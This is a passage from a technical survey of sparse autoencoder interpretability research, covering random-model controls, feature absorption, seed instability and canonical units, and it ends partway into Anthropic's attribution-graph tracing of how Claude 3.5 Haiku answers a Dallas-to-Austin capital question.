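Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers call this lazy training, meaning that the SAE gets most of its explained variance from small adjustments to random directions. They measured the directions only over the first tenth of training. If the directions were still near their random starting points at the end,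 that would be more direct evidence against recovery than any of the benchmark comparisons.

The close editing scores on the other model and layer deserve little weight, because these tests leave too little room for a trained SAE to score clearly higher. On Llama 3 8B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.533 and the soft-frozen one 0.519. But one JumpReLU control in the same experiment scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing. Half of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

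### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on metrics

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded in its abstract that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". It also stated that SAEs recover only 9% of true features, and reported the TopK result only in an appendix. The revised abstract, listed in the ICML 2026 programme, attributes the low recovery to three of four SAE designs and concludes that current evaluation metrics are not enough to establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

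The experiments support the revised conclusion much better than the original one. When a control scores as well as a trained SAE, the result shows that a high score can have other causes, but it doesn't show what the trained SAE has learned. The first version included some of this caution in its closing lines, which said that the work was not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

Korznikov and colleagues now recommend that anyone who cites standard metrics as evidence of feature learning also train all three controls, using the same data and settings as the new SAE and several random seeds where possible. They advise considering the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each metric instead of giving a single pass or fail. This fits their own results, in which the gap ranges from zero on one metric to large on another.

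### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model's weights and trained the SAE as usual. The SAE could still learn whatever the model's activations contained, but the model had learned nothing from text. If latents from this SAE score as well as latents from a trained model, a high score can't show that the latents reflect something the model learned.

They used the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with several alternatives:

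- One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the model.
- Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input.
- A third was the original Pythia model before any training.
- The negative control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

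For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing, with the same model as judge.

The trained and randomised models got similar scores, and the negative control did far worse. Explained variance and the other reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. One standard measure, how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction, is meaningless for a randomised model, which predicts badly with or without an SAE. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data on two of the models and when they varied the dictionary size.

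The example latents suggest that SAEs trained on randomised models score well because their latents detect particular tokens. In one randomised model, a latent fires on the word "small", and its label mentions adjectives describing size. In another, a latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A random network has not learned what these words mean, but it gives the same token the same embedding each time, and enough of that information remains in later layers for an SAE to find it. The negative control removes this consistency, which would explain why its scores drop so sharply.

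Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. For each latent they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most, and took the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but tended to stay low in the randomised models.

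The difference is clearest for individual latents in the largest model. In its randomised versions, latents that responded to more tokens usually had less accurate labels. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging over all latents hides this difference, because single-token latents are easy to label and score well in either kind of model. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the negative control had high entropy too. It separates trained from random models only when combined with the interpretability score.

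Heap and colleagues give two possible explanations for why an SAE can decompose the activations of a random network, and do not choose between them. Text may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve. If an activation is x = Dz plus noise, with z sparse, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz plus noise, which has the same sparse code with different directions. Alternatively, random networks may create sparse structure themselves. In a small experiment, word vectors and random noise with the same mean and variance both became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through an untrained two-layer network.

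Like Korznikov's group, Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusion over time. In the first version, which appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the 2026 version, they changed the title to attribute the problem to the metrics. They now claim only that a high average interpretability score is insufficient evidence that SAEs capture learned information in trained models, and deny that their results show SAEs failing to do so.

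Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the two kinds of randomisation as challenges to different sources of apparent interpretability. An SAE trained on a random model finds something real in the activations, and a label such as "the word *small*" may describe the latent perfectly. But an accurate label does not establish that the latent reflects learned computation. Freezing parts of the SAE tests whether the SAE had to learn its latents to score well, not whether the language model learned the properties they describe.

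Heap and colleagues cite two other comparisons that clearly favoured trained models, one on the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, and one on chess-playing models by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues in 2024. Chess is a useful test because researchers can list in advance many properties that are useful for a model to track, such as whether there is a knight on f3. The latest token in a list of moves is not enough to determine most of these properties, so latents that only identify single tokens, which did so well in the random Pythia models, would be little help in detecting them.

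## Whether the latents are the model's own units

The random controls show that an SAE can score well without recovering the model's features. Another criticism applies even to SAEs that train as intended. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and the latents that minimise it may differ from the features the model uses. Researchers have identified several ways this can happen, mostly in toy models with known features, and then looked for the same faults in language models.

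### Absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, p and c. Because "short" starts with S, c never appears in an activation without p, though p often appears without c. When the model reads "short", its activation is p + c. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents at a strength of 1 to reconstruct this activation, so the L1 penalty (before weighting by λ) is 1 + 1 = 2.

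The SAE can lower this penalty by turning the second latent's direction towards p. The direction (p + c)/√2 also has length 1, and a latent that points along it can reconstruct the activation by itself at a strength of √2:

√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The penalty is now about 1.41, the reconstruction is still perfect, and one latent is active instead of two. The first latent still fires on other words that start with S. Its encoder can do this with a simple subtraction, the amount of p minus the amount of c, which gives 1 for those words and 0 for "short". Training therefore rewards a latent that fires on words starting with S except "short".

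*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this fault absorption and proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as an SAE moves from separate latents to merged ones. The proof allows the merged direction a length of √2, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1. Under the usual limits on length, it falls to 1.41 instead. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but merging frees one of their *k* active latents to represent something else, and they show absorption too.

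The team also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the merged latent that the derivation predicts and still learned the other two features correctly. Absorption can also be partial, so a latent can fire weakly even when its feature is strong. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent fired at about 0.22 if the specific feature was also present, compared with 1 if the general feature fired alone.

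Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a spelling task, because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples followed by a line such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation on "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the Gemma Scope latent closest to it in direction. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

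In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating only the part of latent 1085 that remained after removing the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was still using the first letter of "short", but the SAE represented that information in latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

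Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Their method also stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablation at the word itself has little effect. SAEBench uses a revised measure from Karvonen and colleagues, which compares how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others. This measure works at any layer but does not test whether the latents have a causal effect.

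Absorption is easy to confuse with splitting, in which a latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, another of the Gemma Scope SAEs has one latent for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a lower-case l. An investigator who finds both can still detect every word that starts with the letter. In absorption, the latent fails to activate on some of the words it appears to cover, and an investigator can't tell this from its label or its strongest examples.

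An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing a property. A latent labelled "deception" might fire on most deceptive text but miss a kind that has its own latent. An active latent can also mislead. If an investigator reports that the "short" latent caused an output, the cause may have been the letter S rather than the word.

### Hedging and the number of active latents

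Absorption happens even when an SAE has a latent available for every feature. An SAE with too few latents makes a different mistake, which is to mix features together in one latent. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes this to the reconstruction error. Suppose there is only one latent, p is active alone on half the inputs, and p and c are active together on the other half. A latent that points along p reconstructs the first half perfectly but misses c on the second, so its average squared error is 0.5. A latent that points along 0.85p + 0.53c has errors of 0.28 and 0.10 on the two halves, which gives a lower average of 0.19.

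*Feature Hedging* also describes hedging between features that tend not to occur together, and reports that a stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in that case. In the toy model, an SAE with enough latents learned the true features despite the correlation. Larger dictionaries may therefore reduce hedging, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in them. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is unclear how large a dictionary must be to prevent hedging. An explanation that names a hedged latent attributes the combined effect of two properties to one, and ablating the latent removes part of both.

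The limit on how many latents can be active at once causes similar problems. If an activation contains two features and a TopK SAE can use only one latent, a latent that merges the two features reconstructs the activation best. If the SAE can use four, its loss does not reward it for using only two, and it can split the features into pieces. In the synthetic test described earlier, recovery fell sharply when the limit rose from 20 to 50. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active latents had first-letter latents that were rarely wrong but missed many words, while SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem. The best results came at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The pattern varied by letter, and the team warned against inferring an ideal setting from it.

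### What changes with the random seed

If SAEs recovered the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

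Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

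Unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction, and its label described fragments inside longer words. Someone with only that other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the first latent existed.

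Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because allowing more active latents reduces absorption but also reduces the overlap. They learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. The shared seed may therefore explain part of the similarity between latents on neighbouring layers in that collection.

A much larger study gives a less bleak picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE they calculated

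reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a matching latent) / 95

Two latents counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average match rate was about 75%. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. The 75% is the closest equivalent to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies differ in model, layer type, dictionary size and matching rule.

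Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which automated interpretability scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, latents could still get high scores for their labels, as Heap's group had found with Pythia. But the share of stable latents collapsed, so the decomposition of a trained model is far more repeatable than that of a random one.

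Designs differ a good deal in how repeatable they are, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

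The ReLU SAE is the most stable, but it reconstructs less well than a TopK SAE that uses fewer active latents. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, although it uses slightly more latents per token. More training doesn't eliminate the instability, since about 8% of the main TopK SAE's latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents come from regions of activation space where an SAE can learn any of many sets of directions. In a synthetic example, they scattered 80 features through 32 dimensions and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the scattered features almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE covered the plane with different directions. The pattern is similar in SAEs trained on GPT-2, where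 the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupy in one SAE also describe the unstable latents of another. The team doesn't claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent.

They also tried to fix the problem by pooling the latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief training, the new dictionary's explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. During training, however, some latents moved towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

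Latents that recur across seeds are not necessarily correct. Absorption lowers the loss, so SAEs with different seeds can all learn the same gap in the same latent. The most stable design in the table even uses the L1 penalty, which the derivation of absorption started from. Checking a second seed is still useful. If the latent in an explanation has no counterpart in another SAE that reconstructs equally well, the explanation depends on which SAE the investigator happened to train. The explanation may still be restated as a claim about the group of latents that covers the same region.

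### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would recover the true list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) says that such a list would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. The paper tests completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 Small, with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents.

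The test for completeness was to move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. Some latents increased the error because the smaller SAE already had latents for the same thing, so they could only be swapped in for those counterparts. Others reduced the error by adding information that the smaller SAE lacked. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing whole properties, not just representing the larger SAE's properties more coarsely.

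The larger SAE also differed from the smaller one in more than the latents it added. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary is large enough to hold them, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

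Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It described them with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The team then gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

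The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the average latent isn't a sum of these pieces. The model may well have something specific to Einstein in addition to "scientist" and "German". The experiment doesn't show whether the model computes with the latents or with their parts, and the colour example shows why we can't use sparsity to tell. If we attribute an answer to the Einstein latent, we could be right about the direction but miss that the answer depended only on the part for "German". Ablating the parts separately would show whether it did.

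Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task, though they offer no rule for the choice. They studied only two models, and their dictionaries were far smaller than the largest that Anthropic and OpenAI have trained.

### Curved features and the error term

The objections so far mostly assume that each feature has one direction, which looks wrong for some features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously, including temperature, age and colour. Related values lay near one another along curves or surfaces. Days of the week formed a ring, as earlier work had found. When the researchers moved activations from the centre of "Wednesday" towards the centre of "Thursday",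 the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model writes.

Such a feature could place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Because a latent can't be negative, an SAE could represent the days with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, with at most two active for any day. It could also use seven latents, one for each day. Both reconstruct the days perfectly, but the L1 penalty favours seven latents, because it is 1 for every day with seven and between 1 and 1.41 with four. An SAE that uses four can turn the axes to any angle without affecting the reconstruction, and this kind of freedom makes latents differ between seeds.

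With seven latents, the label "Wednesday" is accurate but leaves out the order of the days. That order is recorded only in the relations between directions, where neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Bhalla and colleagues call the shared set of axes "capture" and the division into local patches "tiling". They report that real SAEs mix the two awkwardly, with many overlapping latents covering the same curve and some much more selective than others. In artificial data with known curved features, capture was best with about four active latents and worsened with fewer or more, so the choice of L0 matters here too.

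Their fix is to leave the SAE unchanged and look for groups of latents that fire together more or less often than chance would predict. On the artificial data, these groups matched the known features and reproduced their shapes. They call this analysis unreliable on real models, because some latents respond to several things, but consider it the best option until better methods exist.

Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, argue that geometry explains several of the negative results on SAEs. If a concept lies along a curve in activation space, SAEs trained with different seeds may cover that curve in different but equally valid ways. Turning up a single latent may also push an activation off the curve, which would make steering brittle. The argument is plausible for concepts with a natural order. It is harder to apply to "starts with S", where the latent fails to fire on some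 words that start with S, or to the many AxBench concepts that have no obvious continuum. Where the argument applies, an explanation that names one latent identifies a position on a curve, but not what the curve is or how the model uses it.

An SAE's latents may also miss part of a feature. Leask's experiment shows that the error term is partly structured. On text where one of the larger SAE's extra latents was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase in the larger SAE's error. Part of the smaller SAE's error was therefore a missing property that more latents could capture. More latents may not capture all of the error, however. Chanin and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues that found some SAE error that doesn't decompose linearly.

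Smith's group used probes on reconstructions to show that the error term can hold information that matters on unfamiliar data. An explanation made only of latents ignores whatever passes through the error term. Some work on tracing computation therefore keeps the error as a separate part of the explanation, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, so that readers can see how much of an effect the latents leave unexplained.

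### When a sparse code has only one answer

Even if every feature has a single direction, an activation may have several equally sparse descriptions. Mathematicians have long known a condition that rules this out, and Bhalla and colleagues build their theorem about curved features on it. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. An activation made from k of them has no other description that uses k or fewer if

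μ < 1/(2k − 1)

With two active directions, the condition requires every pair in the dictionary to have a similarity below 1/3, and the seven day latents break it. Large dictionaries can't come close to meeting the condition. The SAEs in the freezing experiments had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. However evenly one spreads that many directions, some pair must have a similarity of at least about 0.02. The condition therefore can't hold for more than 24 active directions, and those SAEs used an average of 160 per token.

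Recovery may still be possible, because the condition covers the worst case and is stricter than typical data requires. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the 3,200 artificial features in Korznikov's uniform setting, where the condition also fails. But the failure does mean that no general theorem of this kind guarantees that a real SAE's codes are correct. The condition also assumes the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

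Results on learning the dictionary depend on further assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one redesign, Group Bias Adaptation, that assigns target firing rates to groups of latents. In a synthetic test, it recovered every known direction when the targets covered the right range, but only 3.9% of them when they didn't. Nobody knows the right range for a real model in advance.

The encoder adds another difficulty, because it computes every latent in one pass without accounting for what the other latents already explain. In the first example, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a search for the sparsest code would give each direction its own latent. A ReLU encoder can do the same only if the third latent is zero on the first two directions. But (0.6, 0.8) is a positive mixture of those two, so without an offset, any weights that give zero or less on both also give zero or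 less on the mixture, and the third latent never fires. An offset can separate the directions at one strength, but the third latent then fires wrongly when one of the other two directions is strong enough. A TopK encoder with *k* = 1 gets this example right because it keeps only the largest latent.

Slower encoders that search for a better code on each input can reduce this gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a closer approximation to the best sparse code still doesn't show that the code contains the intended features. But running the slower search on the one prompt being explained is a sensible check. If a latent named in the explanation disappears from the better code, it may have fired only because of the encoder's limits.

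### Redesigned SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption, and the "short" example shows why they might work. Suppose the small inner dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". The inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activation p + c by itself. The squared error is 2 if its latent does not fire and 1 if it fires at a strength of 1, so training now penalises the latent for not firing. Karvonen and colleagues report a large lead for Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, which is consistent with this reasoning. But each inner dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so the argument about hedging applies to it. It can lower its error further by tilting the general latent towards c, so the design may replace some absorption with hedging.

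In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. They replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model processed them, to break up properties that usually occur together. They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, using a score that is higher when there is less absorption. With 20 active latents, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, it fell slightly on Gemma.

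Probes on the masked SAEs also did better on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni's study, by about 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, but still did worse than probes on raw activations. Chanin's audit is a reason to be cautious about differences of one or two points between single SAEs. The improvements in absorption are largest when few latents are active, which is when absorption is worst, and are small or negative otherwise.

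Other designs change the unit itself. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns latents in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the single directions of an ordinary SAE with subspaces. Both measure absorption with the first-letter task, now the usual test. The subspace paper also extends the task to families of concepts, which is useful because spelling may not be typical of what investigators want to explain. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe temporal designs, some of which encourage latents to change smoothly over a text, while others separate what the context predicts from what is new. Each design assumes something about how the model organises information, and its value depends on whether that assumption fits the property under study.

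### Using an imperfect dictionary

Several critics think SAEs are still worth using. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of features. Leask's group takes a similar view, and Bhalla's argues that a mismatch between directions and curves doesn't by itself make an SAE worthless. An accurate label remains accurate even if another SAE would divide the same activations differently, and researchers can get a good hypothesis from a latent that isn't one of the model's own units.

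This reply supports the claims that latents describe the model and are useful, but not the claim that they recover the model's own units. It is also a weaker defence of using latents for explanation than for exploration. Investigators who are exploring can work from a list of latents with gaps and duplicates, since they will test whatever looks promising. Investigators who are explaining a behaviour usually claim that a particular latent caused it, and often that other candidates did not. Absorption directly undermines the second claim, because the information may be present even when its usual latent is inactive.

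A further practical test is whether the same latent responds when a request appears in another form. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant context to 1,000 prompts, put them in a different format, or made small edits to their wording and punctuation. They compared the latents at the same point in the original request, using 27 SAEs from eight models. In all 27, added context and new formats changed the latents more than small edits did. The changes were also systematic. On new variants of the same kind, the latents that Mei and Ma had selected moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, against 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool. An explanation based on one form of a request may therefore name a latent that behaves differently in another. The SAE may not be the cause, since the model's own activations also change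 with the context.

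## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer

A latent for Texas may be active while a model answers a question, but this doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. Showing that requires tracing the connections between latents. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in March 2025, is the most direct attempt to explain a commercial model's answers with circuits of sparse latents.

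### Sparse feature circuits

In the earlier *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE latents and used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected a chosen output. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these circuits also include the SAE's error terms.

The best-known application was to a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender, the problem that SAEBench's SCR metric is based on. A person read the labels of the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated those related to gender. This reduced the classifier's reliance on gender without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

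A later experiment found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder cases. He still thinks the argument for it holds, because very few other techniques can remove a known bias when no data isolate it. One respondent questioned whether developers would often face this problem, since they could put the same effort into collecting better data. Deleting words also needs no labelled data, so it is a fair alternative to the circuit method when the bias depends on recognisable words, but the circuit method would have a clearer advantage when no list of words captures the bias.

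### Replacing part of the model

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token with a large set of neurons. An SAE describes an activation at one point in this series of layers. To trace an effect from a latent in one layer to a latent in the next, an investigator has to follow it through the MLP's neurons, whose response to a change depends on what else is active.

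A transcoder avoids this problem by taking the place of the neurons. Researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If a(k) stands for the latents at layer k, and D(k→l) for the directions they add at layer l, the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

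ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Training reduces both the squared error at every layer and a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a latent becomes more active, so it shrinks strong latents less than an L1 penalty would.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The team also studied a small 18-layer research model, whose largest transcoder had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and an error of 11.5%.

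Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong input from earlier layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

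A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The team therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds back the transcoder's error at every token and layer. It also copies the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, which set how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the scaling factors used to normalise activations in that run.

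The local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original, because its error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. The outputs would match even if the transcoder predicted zero everywhere, since the error terms would then contain the whole MLP computation. The match is therefore not evidence that the latents explain the answer, which depends on how much of the computation runs through them.

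### Building the attribution graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, each latent's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is how strongly it affects the target on this prompt. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" latent. It contributes 1.5. If a "state" latent contributes 0.4 and an error node 0.1, the Texas latent's total input is 2.0, and it fires if this exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder can't explain where they come from.

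Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each by the total input to its target. In the example, Dallas supplies 75% of the input to Texas. If Texas then supplied 40% of the input to the output, the path from Dallas through Texas would count for 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Adding up the paths of every length gives each node's influence on the output:

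B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is the table of these shares and I is the identity matrix. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves 1 in 10 nodes and 1 in 500 edges.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group latents by hand. In a prompt about an invented organisation, three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The model is completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter matters, and the team treats the three latents as one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every situation they needed.

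The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph's predictions on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of latents, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, and run the original model from that point. They then check whether later latents and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

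The team first grouped the relevant latents. The "capital" group includes latents that respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. The "Texas" group includes latents for subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government. Another group promotes capitals as answers, and a "say Austin" group promotes the word "Austin". One latent in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the team labelled it by its effect on the output.

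The graph contains these connections:

1. The "Dallas" latents, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" latents.
2. The "capital" latents activate the latents for saying a capital.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" latents.
4. "Dallas" also promotes "say Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The graph therefore contains both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. To test the graph, the team suppressed each group in the original model. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the team suppressed "Dallas", the Texas latents became less active, but the latents for saying a capital were largely unaffected. The model's top answers became Albany and Sacramento, with a probability of about a third each. The model still produced state capitals but had lost the information about which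 state.

Then came a more specific test. On a matching prompt about Oakland, the team found latents for California. It suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and turned on the California ones, leaving the word "Dallas" in place. The model now answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results for this swap and four others:

| Latents replacing "Texas" | Multiplier | Top answer | Probability |
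|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Changing the intermediate step switched the answer to the matching capital in all five cases, even though the shortcut from "Dallas" was still available. The model must also have a fairly general way of combining a place with a request for its capital. The swap does not show how much the original answer depended on Texas and how much on the shortcut.

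Swapping in the three places outside the United States required much larger multipliers, which is a reason for some caution. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the latents for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. The California and Georgia swaps are better evidence about the normal computation because they depart less from it.

### Planning a rhyme

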